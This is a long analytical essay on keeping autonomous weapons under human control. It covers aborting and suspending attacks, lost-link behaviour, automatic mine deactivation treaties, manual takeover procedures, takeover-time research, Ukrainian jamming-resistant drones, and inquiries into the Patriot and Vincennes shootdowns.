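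The risk of excessive civilian harm is often temporary. If a bus stops beside an armoured vehicle, the operator can suspend the attack until the bus has gone. In SIPRI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) note that a new attack presumably requires new legal assessments, while resuming a suspended one may not. They add that the two may be hard to tell apart, for example when a user alters the target profile. In practice the distinction should matter little to the operator, who must check before resuming either way that the bus has left and nobody else has arrived.

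The clause on cancelling attacks does not mention surrender, but another article of Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on people who clearly express an intention to surrender, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. A weapon aimed at those people must abort its attack. Their armoured vehicle remains a lawful target, so if the weapon is aimed at the vehicle, the operator may only need to suspend the attack until the crew have walked clear.

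Deactivation is the right response when the problem is in the weapon itself. If the munition keeps selecting farm vehicles, switching off its ability to attack prevents those strikes without relying on the operator to catch and veto each mistake.

An attacker who carelessly fails to notice a problem does not breach the duty to cancel an attack, but may breach the duty to verify the target. After American aircraft bombed a hospital in Grenada in 1983, the United States said the pilots could not have identified it as a hospital. That defence implies the pilots would have had to stop if they had recognised the hospital.

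Governments have disagreed about whether the duty to cancel an attack applies to junior personnel. Switzerland declared that the precautions bound only commanders at battalion level or above, but later withdrew this reservation. Britain declared that the duty to cancel applies to people with both the authority and the practical ability to do so. On that reading, an army could give an operator a working abort button but withhold permission to press it. This would be hard to defend, because an operator of any rank who knowingly lets an attack on civilians continue takes part in it. Standing orders should therefore let anyone at the controls stop an attack, even if only a commander may start or resume one.

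### Wave-offs and guided bombs

Some loitering munitions have a "wave-off", which lets an operator abort the final dive without losing the weapon. AeroVironment advertises this feature for its Switchblade, a small American munition that soldiers launch from a tube. After the munition pulls out of its dive, the operator can send it against the same target or another one.

A wave-off works only if the munition has enough height left to pull out of its dive. Suppose a munition dives at 60 degrees to the ground at 50 metres per second and can curve upwards with an acceleration of 20 metres per second squared (invented figures). The radius of its curve is the speed squared divided by the acceleration, or 2,500 ÷ 20 = 125 metres. It loses 125 × (1 − cos 60°) = 62.5 metres of height before it levels out, so it must begin the manoeuvre at least that far above the ground. Doubling the speed quadruples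 the radius to 500 metres and the height needed to 250 metres, and also gives the operator less time to respond.

A bomb has no engine, so it cannot climb away, but the aircrew can sometimes steer it to a harmless place. A laser-guided bomb flies towards a spot that the aircrew or troops on the ground mark with a laser. If civilians appear, the aircrew can move the spot to an empty field, and the bomb follows as far as its remaining height and speed allow. The aircrew cannot redirect a bomb that steers to coordinates fixed before release unless it carries a data link.

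Before releasing the bomb, the crew should choose an empty field where they could divert it. Suppose the bomb can shift its point of impact by 30 metres for each second left in its fall, and the nearest empty field is 150 metres from the target. The crew must then start diverting it at least five seconds before impact. With three seconds left, they could shift it by only 90 metres, which might take it away from a bus and into a house. They also need to know that the field is empty, because the bomb will probably still explode there.

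### How stopping an attack can cause harm

When an operator stops a munition in the air, it drops fragments on the ground below if it destroys itself, and may fall whole on somebody if it only disarms. The operator in the road example may therefore do better to fly the munition to open ground before shutting it down, if it has enough fuel and the controls still work.

Experts drafting a manual on the law of air and missile warfare considered a similar problem with enemy aircraft. They largely rejected a general duty to choose where to hit an aircraft so that it crashes away from civilians, reasoning that attackers can seldom foresee where they will hit it and have little time to weigh alternatives. They made an exception for rare cases in which the attacker controls the skies and has time to wait. An army that stops its own munition is usually closer to this exception because, until its operators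 lose the link, they know where the munition is and can choose when to bring it down.

Disarming also leaves explosive behind. *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), a treaty on mines and booby-traps annexed to the same convention under which the GGE meets, distinguishes three automatic mechanisms:

- Self-destruction destroys the munition.
- Self-neutralisation makes it inoperable.
- Self-deactivation makes it inoperable because an essential component, such as a battery, is irreversibly exhausted.

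After the second or third, the object is still full of explosive. A child may find it, and a farmer cannot tell by looking whether it works. If a specification requires only "deactivation", whoever clears the land has to deal with this problem.

When the weapon is defending people, stopping it exposes them to attack. The US Navy training text *Close-In Weapons Subsystem* describes the Phalanx as a ship's final defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. Suppose a missile flies at 300 metres per second and the gun can start hitting it at 1,500 metres, five seconds before it reaches the ship (invented figures). If the operator holds fire for three seconds to check that it is not a friendly aircraft, the missile is 600 metres away when the gun starts firing. Even if the gun then destroys it, wreckage may reach the ship.

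Holding the Phalanx gun's fire carries different risks on land than at sea. According to the US Department of Defense, the Navy has adapted the gun to defend against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. Bullets that miss a missile at sea normally fall into the water, but those fired over a base near a town may land among houses. Holding fire protects the people there but endangers anyone the mortar round would hit. The crew have no time to weigh these risks during an engagement, so commanders should decide beforehand which directions the gun may fire in automatically.

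### What the weapon does when it loses its link

A weapon that loses contact with its operator follows whatever behaviour its designers or users chose in advance. There are five main options.

| Lost-link behaviour | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The enemy cannot stop the attack by jamming the link | Nobody can stop the attack if the situation changes |
| Return | Takes the weapon away from the target and may save it | Needs fuel, working navigation and a safe place to land, and may bring an armed weapon over friendly troops |
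| Loiter | Gives the link time to recover | Uses fuel, exposes the weapon to enemy fire and only postpones the choice |
| Disarm | Ends the threat of an attack without an explosion | The weapon still falls, and somebody may find or reuse its explosive |
| Self-destruct | Leaves less for civilians to find or the enemy to copy | Scatters debris wherever the weapon happens to be, and a false alarm wastes it |

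Continuing an attack is easiest to justify over empty sea, where an operator is unlikely to learn anything that would make the attack unlawful. Over a road that civilians use, the default should be to avoid attacking. This default has a precedent in the Vietnam War, when American aircrews had instructions to bring their bombs home if they could not positively identify their targets.

Designers can combine the options. The munition over the road might stop selecting targets as soon as it loses the link, circle for a minute in case contact returns, then fly to a preselected patch of empty ground and disarm before landing. If jamming also disrupts satellite navigation, the munition needs another way to find that ground, or it may come down in a village.

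A break in the link during the dive is harder to handle. A munition that pulls out after every half-second interruption may never complete an attack, but if it ignores all interruptions, the operator cannot abort while the link is down. The software could allow a short break, perhaps two seconds, and then pull out if there is still enough height. During that time the munition acts on a slightly outdated assessment, much as any missile does after launch. Planners should add the allowed break to the time they expect an abort to take.

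Jamming deserves separate treatment because an enemy is most likely to do it near the things it wants to protect. The link may therefore work much less often where the weapon attacks than it does on average. The link may also fail in only one direction. If the enemy blocks the commands but not the video, the operator can see the ambulance arrive but can't stop the attack.

Engineers can reduce this risk by having the operator's station continuously send a permission signal that the weapon must receive to be allowed to attack. The operator stops an attack by interrupting the signal. Jamming can block an ordinary stop command, which has to get through at the moment of danger, but jamming the permission signal prevents the weapon from attacking.

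As an invented example, suppose jamming blocks the link in 20 of every 100 missions, and something that makes the attack unlawful happens in 5 of every 100, regardless of jamming. With a stop command, both happen in about one mission per hundred, and nobody can prevent the unlawful strike. Requiring a permission signal instead prevents that strike, but it also prevents about 19 lawful attacks. Once the enemy learns that jamming turns the weapon away, it has a strong incentive to jam more.

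A commander facing heavy jamming will therefore be tempted to let the weapon continue without a link. That may be lawful in the right setting, but the commander can no longer count the abort button as a precaution. An army that expects to lose the link over the target and has set the weapon to continue must plan the attack as though nobody could intervene, with whatever tighter limits that requires.

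### Mines and torpedoes that had to become harmless

States dealt with weapons that nobody could recall long before they had radio links to lose. The Hague Convention VIII of 1907, whose text the U.S. Department of State reproduces, restricted "automatic submarine contact mines", which explode when a ship touches them. Its first article contains three rules:

- An unanchored mine must become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid it ceases to control it.
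- An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose from its mooring.
- A torpedo must become harmless once it has missed its mark.

Each rule has a counterpart in an autonomous weapon. The one-hour limit works like a lost-link timer, because it starts when control ends. The rule on moorings resembles an area limit that disarms a munition when it leaves its permitted zone. The torpedo rule prevents a failed attack from leaving behind a live weapon that could hit somebody else.

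The convention is a weaker precedent than it may appear. It applied only if every state fighting in the war was a party to it. States without suitable mines only had to convert their stocks "as soon as possible". For anchored mines that stayed in place, states promised only to do their utmost to make them harmless within a limited time. According to *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, an article on the treaty's history, the convention has never been strictly applicable in any war since 1907 and does not cover modern influence mines, though it has influenced customary law. It does show that governments accepted automatic disarming in principle more than a century ago, but they did not require that anyone be able to switch off a particular mine.

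Amended Protocol II sets numerical standards for anti-personnel mines that forces deliver remotely, for example by artillery or from aircraft. No more than 10% of the activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days of being laid. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, so that after 120 days no more than one activated mine in a thousand still works as a mine. The protocol has been in force since December 1998 and has 106 parties, according to the United Nations' *Protocol II, as amended on 3 May 1996*.

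If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 may therefore remain intact after 30 days, and up to 10 may still work after 120 days. If the self-destruction mechanism only just meets its standard, the backup has to disable at least 990 of the remaining 1,000, or 99%. Neither mechanism has to meet the 120-day limit alone, but the combination works only if they fail for different reasons. A fault that disabled both could leave far more than 10 live mines.

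These mines still pose considerable danger. All 10,000 may be live during the first few weeks. After 120 days, nobody can tell from the outside which ten of the thousand intact mines still work, so people have to avoid all of them. The later treaty banning anti-personnel mines makes no exception for those that destroy themselves.

*Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* gives armies two options for anti-personnel mines laid by hand. The mines can meet the same standards, or the army can place them in a marked and fenced area, have military personnel monitor it, and clear the mines before leaving. The GGE on LAWS offered a similar choice between people and mechanisms by using "and/or" in its deactivation measure. But the protocol excuses an army from fencing and monitoring if enemy action forces it out of the area, so mines without a timer can stay live and unguarded. Similarly, a munition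 whose only safeguard is an abort button has no working safeguard when the enemy jams its link.

A timer needs no link and no attention, so it can switch a weapon off when the operator has lost contact or is not watching. It can also keep working for months, when no army could watch every mine. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac report that the United States and France have suggested such built-in mechanisms as precautions. Other states reply that these mechanisms cannot replace the judgement that the law requires from people who plan or decide on an attack. The objection is right that a timer responds only to the passing of time. It will not stop an attack because an ambulance appears, and it may disarm the munition just as a lawful target appears on an empty stretch of road.

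If an ambulance arrives, an operator can wait for it to leave instead of giving up the attack. A weapon that relies on an operator during the attack should also carry a timer that disarms it if the operator can no longer reach it. The timer should run from the last confirmed contact as well as from launch. Otherwise, a munition that loses its link ten minutes into a two-hour mission could remain armed for another hour and fifty minutes with nobody able to stop it.

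## Taking manual control of the weapon

An operator who switches off a munition in flight has little control over where it comes down. Taking manual control avoids this problem and lets the operator finish an attack that the software should not finish alone. The operator then has to take over some or all of the tasks the software was handling, often at a few seconds' notice.

### Partial and full takeover

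Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish four functions of a weapon: trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility. A weapon may perform some of these by itself while a person performs the others. A precision-guided munition, for example, moves and triggers by itself but does not choose its target. An operator can also take over one function of an autonomous weapon and leave the rest to the software. The table applies this to the munition over the road and lists the sensors separately because an operator may want to point the camera without choosing a target.

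| The operator takes over | The software still | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Firing only | Flies, searches and aims | The aim shifts to another vehicle just before the operator orders the dive |
| Sensors only | Flies, selects targets and attacks | The software loses its target, or selects something new that the operator has zoomed in on |
| Navigation only | Selects targets and attacks | The munition attacks something along the operator's new route |
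| Everything | Carries out commands and keeps the aircraft stable | The operator has to fly, watch and judge all at once |

Taking over only the sensors or only the navigation is risky because the operator may feel in charge while the munition can still attack by itself. For a weapon like this one, taking over either function should suspend automatic attacks unless the operator expressly allows them to continue. Ship defences are again an exception, because turning a camera towards one aircraft should not switch off the gun.

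### The handover step by step

*A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes a similar procedure for driverless cars that need help from a remote operator. The car alerts the operator while it carries out a "minimal risk maneuver", which usually ends with the car stopped. The operator connects, assesses the situation and takes over once the car is in a safe state. After handing control back, the operator monitors the car for a while before disconnecting.

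A munition in flight cannot stop, so the closest it can come to standing still is to circle at a safe height with automatic attacks suspended. Once it has begun its dive, it cannot wait safely, so the operator has to take over a weapon that is seconds from impact.

The next table adapts the procedure to the munition. At every step, the crew must know who can fire.

| Step | What must be unambiguous | Who can fire |
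|---|---|---|
| Request | Who wants the handover, and which functions it covers | Nobody, once the munition receives the request |
| Display of the current state | Mode, target, height, speed, fuel, age of the picture, whether the warhead is armed | Nobody |
| Transfer of authority | The moment when control passes, and the one console that receives it | Nobody |
| Confirmation | That the munition has accepted the transfer, and which functions remain automatic | The operator, if the transfer includes firing |
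| Manual action | Whose commands the munition obeys | The same operator |
| Return to autonomous operation | The mission limits and target list that now apply | The software, after an express order from the operator |

An operator's request for manual control should not need the software's agreement, because the software may be the source of the problem. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) models both an agreed handover and a human override that needs no agreement. The operator overrides the machine when the advantage of human control passes a threshold, equal to a fixed quantity divided by the operator's propensity to intervene. If that propensity halves, the advantage must be twice as large before the operator steps in. The paper links a high propensity to alert operators, who intervene early, and a low one to tired or trusting operators, who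 wait longer. Because this is a mathematical model, an army cannot use it to predict how long its own tired operators would wait.

A crash in 2006 shows the danger of transferring control in a hurry. A Predator B drone belonging to US Customs and Border Protection crashed near Nogales, Arizona, after its pilot switched control from one console to another. The consoles were nearly identical, but a lever that controlled the engine on the console flying the drone adjusted the camera on the other. According to SKYbrary's *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006*, the checklist required the pilot to match the two sets of controls before switching. He was in a hurry and did not. The lever on the second console was in the fuel cutoff position, so the engine lost fuel as soon as that console took over.

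Flight Safety Foundation (2007) recounts that the pilot saw the drone losing height but did not know why. The NTSB, the American accident investigator, blamed the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of a flight instructor from the control station. It also listed repeated console lockups as a factor. Control passed between two consoles in this case, but taking over from software carries the same hazard. If the lever had been a trigger, the transfer could have fired a weapon. Software can prevent this by blocking the transfer until the controls match and the trigger is in its safe position.

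Returning control to the software also needs an explicit order. In the procedure for cars, the operator can request the return, the car can offer it, or the system can transfer control automatically. An automatic return would be dangerous with a munition. If it happened whenever the operator let go of the controls or the link failed, the software would regain the power to attack just when nobody was checking. The operator may also have flown the munition outside its search area, or people may have arrived in the meantime. It is safest to treat the return as a new activation and check the mission limits again.

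### What changes in law

While an operator has taken over both targeting and firing, the weapon is manually operated (L1), even if the Pentagon's approval process still treats it as autonomous. The operator must now make the targeting judgements that the software had been making, starting with verifying the target.

The operator may use the software's findings as evidence. If the software has matched a radar signal to an enemy air-defence system, the operator need not repeat the analysis. But the operator has to decide whether the match is enough to justify an attack, and whether anything on the screen contradicts it. If the operator hit a farm vehicle that was plainly visible, the software's earlier selection of that target would be a poor explanation.

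A partial takeover changes less. If the operator takes over only the firing, the software still proposes the target and a human has to approve the attack, as at L3. If the operator takes over only the navigation, the attack remains autonomous, but the operator's route determines which objects the munition can find. The duty of constant care therefore requires the operator to consider what lies along that route.

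### When to take over instead of stopping

Taking manual control is better than stopping the attack when the target is lawful but the attack needs human judgement. Suppose the munition has selected an armoured vehicle and somebody waves a white cloth from its hatch. The software recognises the vehicle but not the gesture. Switching the munition off would protect the crew, but the operator would be unable to use it if they then opened fire. An operator who takes control of the camera and the firing can keep watching, attack if the crew fight on, or wait until they have surrendered and walked clear.

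Manual control can also reduce the harm from an attack that goes ahead, which a stop button cannot do. For example, the operator might choose the direction of the dive so that a near miss lands in a field instead of among houses.

The other good reason to take manual control is to steer a weapon away from people. If the munition develops a fault above a village, the operator should switch off its ability to attack before flying it to empty ground, because otherwise it could attack something on the way. At 50 metres per second, it would reach an empty quarry two kilometres away in 40 seconds.

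Taking manual control can make an attack worse if the operator has less information than the software. The software may combine infrared and radar data while the operator sees only compressed video, so a vehicle that the sensors distinguish clearly may appear on the screen as a grey shape, leaving the operator to guess what it is. The display should show the operator the sensor data behind the software's choice, and an operator who still cannot identify the vehicle should call off the attack.

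The operator may also be unable to fly the weapon by hand. If the video reaches the screen one second late (an invented figure), the munition is already 50 metres beyond the position shown. The operator's corrections then come late, and the operator may overshoot and then overcorrect. Firlej and Taeihagh add that people can lose skill at tasks they delegate to machines, so an army that relies on operators to take control has to keep them in practice. Designers can make the task easier by letting the operator mark a point on the screen while the autopilot steers.

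Mistakes about which mode is active can be as serious as mistakes about the target. An operator who thinks the munition is under manual control may fly it low over a convoy while the software can still attack. A ship's crew may believe the gun will fire automatically when someone actually has to pull the trigger. The Patriot officer who ordered launchers to "ready" made this kind of mistake.

### Supervising many weapons at once

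Taking over one weapon takes the operator's attention away from all the others. Suppose one person supervises ten munitions, and each needs manual control for three minutes in every hour (invented figures). The operator would spend half of each hour flying one munition at a time while the other nine searched unsupervised. If two needed manual control at the same time, the second could fly nine kilometres during a three-minute wait.

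Armies have strong reasons to accept this arrangement. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* reports that Ukraine sees autonomy as a way for its smaller army to resist Russia, in part because one person might eventually direct many systems. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) describes the difficulty of achieving meaningful control without limiting what the autonomous system can do, and proposes replacing the idea of human control with human command. A commander can give ten munitions a common task but cannot watch ten cameras at once, and so could miss an ambulance that appears in one of them.

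One solution is to suspend attacks by the other nine munitions whenever the operator takes over one. They can continue searching and save their proposed targets for approval. The army loses some of the speed it wanted from the swarm, and some targets will escape. A second operator would reduce that loss, although the staffing formula SIPRI cites would require many more people.

### How long people need to regain control

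Most of the evidence on takeover times comes from automated driving. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers to take control from an automated car in a simulator while either monitoring it or reading a newspaper. The simulated speed was 70 miles per hour, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), and the situations were not critical. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control. Those reading a newspaper were slower, and their times varied more.

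Averages from larger collections of studies are much shorter. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Mean takeover times averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Using a handheld device added 1.33 seconds on average. Drivers who had already taken over once in the experiment were about a second faster the next time. Drivers also took over about 1.4 seconds faster when the alarm used sound or vibration than when it was purely visual, though few studies tested this.

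The longest times partly reflect how much time drivers had. The mean of almost 20 seconds came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, which gave participants no reason to rush, so it does not show that people need 20 seconds in an emergency. Planning around 2.72 seconds would be wrong, because this is an average of averages. If nine out of ten operators took 2 seconds and the other took 12, their mean would be 3 seconds, but one in ten would still miss a 4-second limit.

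In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles and found no takeover time that fits every situation. They also warn that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators, and almost all the studies in the 129-study analysis used simulators. In the real-car tests described in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars signalled the driver to take over only about half a second before leaving their lane. Few people could respond that quickly, even if they had performed well in a simulator.

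Drivers who take control quickly also do not necessarily control the vehicle well. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, note that the 129-study analysis did not measure the quality of the takeover. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, a review of 51 studies, associates shorter takeover times with harsher acceleration, less stable lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. Emergencies may explain part of this, since they make people react quickly and make crashes more likely.

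These results transfer only partly to weapons. Driving studies normally stop timing when the driver first brakes or steers. At 50 metres per second, the munition covers 136 metres in 2.72 seconds and 1,285 metres in 25.7 seconds, and its operator may still have to work out whether the vehicle on the screen is a lawful target. The operator also has a narrow, delayed picture and cannot brake the munition, while a driver sits in the car, sees the whole road and can usually brake.

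Drivers in these studies mostly responded to an alarm or an obvious hazard, whereas an operator who notices an ambulance has to start the takeover unprompted. According to *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation*, researchers have rarely studied transfers that drivers start themselves in non-urgent situations. Drivers in the Southampton experiment also received a request every 30 to 45 seconds, but a weapon operator might watch an empty road for an hour before needing to take over.

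However, trained crews who expect to take over may be faster than members of the public reading a newspaper. The driving studies support this, since drivers took over faster with repetition. The studies are therefore better evidence of what changes takeover time, such as distraction, practice and the type of alarm, than of how many seconds a crew will need. An army has to measure its crews' takeover time with its own operators on the actual weapon.

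### When jamming hands control to the machine

In Ukraine, control often passes from the pilot to the software at the end of an attack. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025) describes drones that lock onto the camera image of a target and keep flying towards it after jamming cuts the pilot's connection. Ukraine has introduced dozens of these systems, some of them in thousands of drones, and Russia also uses the technology. One pilot said that without it he could not have hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away.

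The software usually flies only the last stretch, a few hundred metres according to BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*. Jamming is one reason for using it. Another is the loss of satellite connection in steep dives, which El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* reports can happen to the Hornet attack drone because its antenna no longer points at the satellites.

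The machine therefore takes control just when the pilot can no longer intervene. If a drone covers the last 300 metres at a hypothetical 30 metres per second, the pilot can do nothing for ten seconds, even if a bus pulls up beside the target. In the earlier example of a permission signal, by contrast, jamming stops the attack.

A target lock does not by itself make a drone an autonomous weapon, because the pilot still chooses the particular target, as with a fire-and-forget missile. Ukraine maintains that a human must make any decision to strike. The lock may also protect civilians, since a jammed drone without it can crash anywhere. But the pilot has to complete every check before the link fails, and the software will follow the chosen vehicle even if it was wrongly identified. Locking on later shortens the time the drone flies unsupervised, but increases the risk that the link fails before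 the pilot can lock on.

Some accounts suggest the software does more than follow the pilot's choice. The pilot who described the tank attack said if he placed his aim point "2-3 kilometres away from the car", the system would adjust to the car, though he may have meant the drone's distance from the car rather than an error in his aim. Either way, on a busy road the software could settle on the wrong vehicle. In Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026), the defence ministry describes software that analyses live video in the final phase to identify military equipment. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes an operator guiding a drone to an area where it searches for the target on its own. He warns that an error on a 200-kilometre flight could endanger friendly troops or civilians.

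A drone that finds its own target after losing contact is an autonomous weapon under the definition used here, whatever the pilot did earlier in the flight. Most of these accounts come from Ukrainian officials, soldiers and analysts, who have an interest in presenting the drones as effective and under human control. An analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment told reporters that every system now on the battlefield keeps a human substantially involved, especially in choosing the target. That may be accurate for target locks, but it is harder to reconcile with drones that search for their own targets. A buyer should ask whether the software can change targets after it loses the link, and whether the pilot can release the lock while the link still works.

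### The dispute over the SGR-A1

The SGR-A1 is a South Korean sentry gun that Samsung Techwin and Korea University developed for the Demilitarized Zone, the strip of land between the two Koreas. Its cameras detect and track people. The gun treats anyone who enters the zone as an enemy and uses voice recognition to check for an access code. An operator can speak to the person through the gun's audio system and can override the gun.

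Accounts differ on whether the gun can fire by itself. Researchers at California Polytechnic State University wrote in 2008 that either a soldier or the robot, in a fully automatic mode, could fire it. In 2010 a Samsung Techwin spokesman denied that the robots could fire automatically at objects or people they detected. Firlej and Taeihagh agree with the company, classifying the gun's targeting, but not its triggering, as autonomous. Both earlier statements could be true if the company built an automatic mode into only some versions. The project is highly classified, so outsiders cannot easily check.

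If the gun can fire only when a soldier fires it, there is no automatic firing to take over, and the gun operates at L3 or below. If it has an automatic mode, the soldier must know whether that mode is on and be able to switch to manual firing before the gun shoots. This matters most when the person approaching is trying to surrender or defect and so has no access code.

Manual firing is also practical because, when one person crosses the zone, the soldiers normally have time to take control, speak to the person and decide whether to shoot. Someone who runs towards the gun at three metres per second from a kilometre away needs more than five minutes to reach it. A mass assault could leave the soldiers much less time.

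## Whether operators intervene when they should, and how to test it

An operator with a working control and enough time to use it may still fail to notice a problem, notice it and do nothing, or step in when the weapon is right. These failures need different remedies, so an army that counts only the attacks that went wrong will not know what to fix. Official inquiries into two shootdowns by Patriot batteries in 2003 and one by an American cruiser in 1988 show how these failures happen.

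### The Tornado and the F/A-18

Patriot batteries were deployed in the 2003 Iraq war to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, they engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same thirty days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. With about 60 batteries deployed, the board estimated that there were millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat, so even a tiny error rate could cause an accident.

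The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF's inquiry into the first accident, on 22 March 2003. A British Tornado returning from Iraq had just begun its descent towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft are meant to answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, as the rules of engagement allowed, and both airmen died.

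The crew could have held their fire. The inquiry found that they had about a minute to decide, and that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Hawley (2007) puts the decision time at less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review for the US Army Research Laboratory. The two times may be measured from different points. A crew with a minute might be able to consult another unit, while a crew with ten seconds can do little more than accept or reject what the screen shows.

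Even with a full minute, this crew had little to check the screen against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. Coalition aircraft used two kinds of IFF, and nobody had loaded the codes for one of them into the battery. The Tornado's own IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The software's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile covered missiles from all over the world, not just the ones Iraq was known to have, and were so broad that a Tornado descending to land met them.

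The RAF inquiry counted all of these as contributory factors, along with the Army's training of the crew, who had practised recognising threats in general but had little practice at recognising false alarms. US Central Command investigated separately and found that the crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The two findings are compatible, and the rules need changing if a crew can follow them all and still shoot down a friendly aircraft.

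After this accident, commanders put the launchers on standby. On 2 April a Patriot nevertheless shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's finding that one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later a second battery also reported a missile and concluded that it was itself among the targets. Each report made the others seem more credible, but the batteries used the same kind of radar and software, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it must have seemed.

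Hawley's later study of Patriot gives a different account, in which radar interference created a false track where there was no missile, and the interceptor's own seeker then found the F/A-18. The accounts also differ on whether anyone decided to fire. Central Command says the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, while Hawley says the officer meant only to ready the launchers and the system, in automatic mode, then fired.

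The crew could still have aborted the missile in flight. An Army board concluded that they had enough evidence to do so and recommended a reprimand for the officer. Hawley calls this hindsight bias, because the crew believed they were shooting at a missile. Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted, although its investigation also found violations of launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. Hawley's objection seems right about the officer, since nobody aborts an attack they have no reason to doubt. But if the evidence was there, the Army also needed to ask why the crew did not get it in a form they could use.

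Hawley's 2007 review traces the causes to well before the war. Operational tests had shown that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the developers did not fully fix the problem and the Army did not teach crews about it. Everyone assumed that operators would catch the errors, but Hawley found that no one had ever tested this. The Army also taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. His later study concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

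### When people misread correct data

The Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot operators more control, which was a sensible response to crews trusting the software too much. But human control has failed just as badly. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when its crew mistook an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, for an F-14 fighter. The crew shot it down, killing 290 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*.

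This time the computer had the right data. The airliner was flying slowly and climbing in a civilian air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reports that investigators found the crew had misinterpreted data from the ship's Aegis system and concluded that the aircraft was descending at the speed of a fighter. The captain, Will Rogers, had less than four minutes to decide whether to fire.

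One mistake was a mix-up over track numbers. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* explains that Rogers asked for an update on track 4474, the number Aegis had first given the airliner. By then the computer had matched the airliner with a track from another American ship, the Sides, and was using that ship's number, 4131. It had reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet. Rogers heard that 4474 was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet, but the airliner was climbing at 360 knots.

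The captain of the Sides, David Carlson, had correctly judged the aircraft to be an airliner in time to intervene. He did not pass on his assessment because he assumed that the Vincennes had a better radar picture than he did.

Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said Rogers never got the clear evidence he thought he needed that the aircraft was not joining the fight. A captain who looks for proof that an aircraft is harmless will fire when the information is missing. The airliner had not answered the ship's radio warnings, just as the Tornado had not answered the IFF challenge. In both cases the crew that fired took silence as a sign of hostility, but an aircraft can also be silent because its equipment has failed or its pilots are not listening.

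The Vincennes case shows that putting a person in charge does not by itself protect anyone, though it does not show that people are worse than software at identifying aircraft. Training operators to distrust the computer would not have helped the airliner, because the crew of the Vincennes misread a computer that was right. Such training might have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crew believed a computer that was wrong.

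### What experiments add

Inquiries study cases that went badly wrong, so they cannot show how often operators make such mistakes. Experiments can measure that rate, at least for the people and tasks tested.

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, has studied people who redirect Tomahawk missiles in flight. In a 2004 paper on automation bias, she argued that people tend to ignore or not look for information that contradicts a computer's solution, and that time pressure can make this worse. In an experiment published in 2007, she and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles and reassign them to urgent targets. With 16 missiles, participants did significantly worse on three measures of performance and were less aware of the situation. The results suggested that performance drops once an operator is busy more than about 70% of the time.

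That experiment is better evidence about workload than about automation bias. The limit of sixteen missiles depends on the display and on how often the missiles need attention. A person watching video from munitions over a busy road might reach 70% with only two or three.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias more directly in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task in which they could get advice from a human or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People who knew a little were more likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. If military operators behave similarly, a short introductory course could make them more trusting without making them better at spotting errors.

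However, the participants were members of the public answering a survey, and nobody's life depended on their answers. Trained crews might do better, or might trust a familiar system even more. The participants also didn't have to watch a weapon work correctly for hours before it made one mistake, a task that the general who asked for Hawley's investigation described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". An army needs to test whether its own crews intervene when they should.

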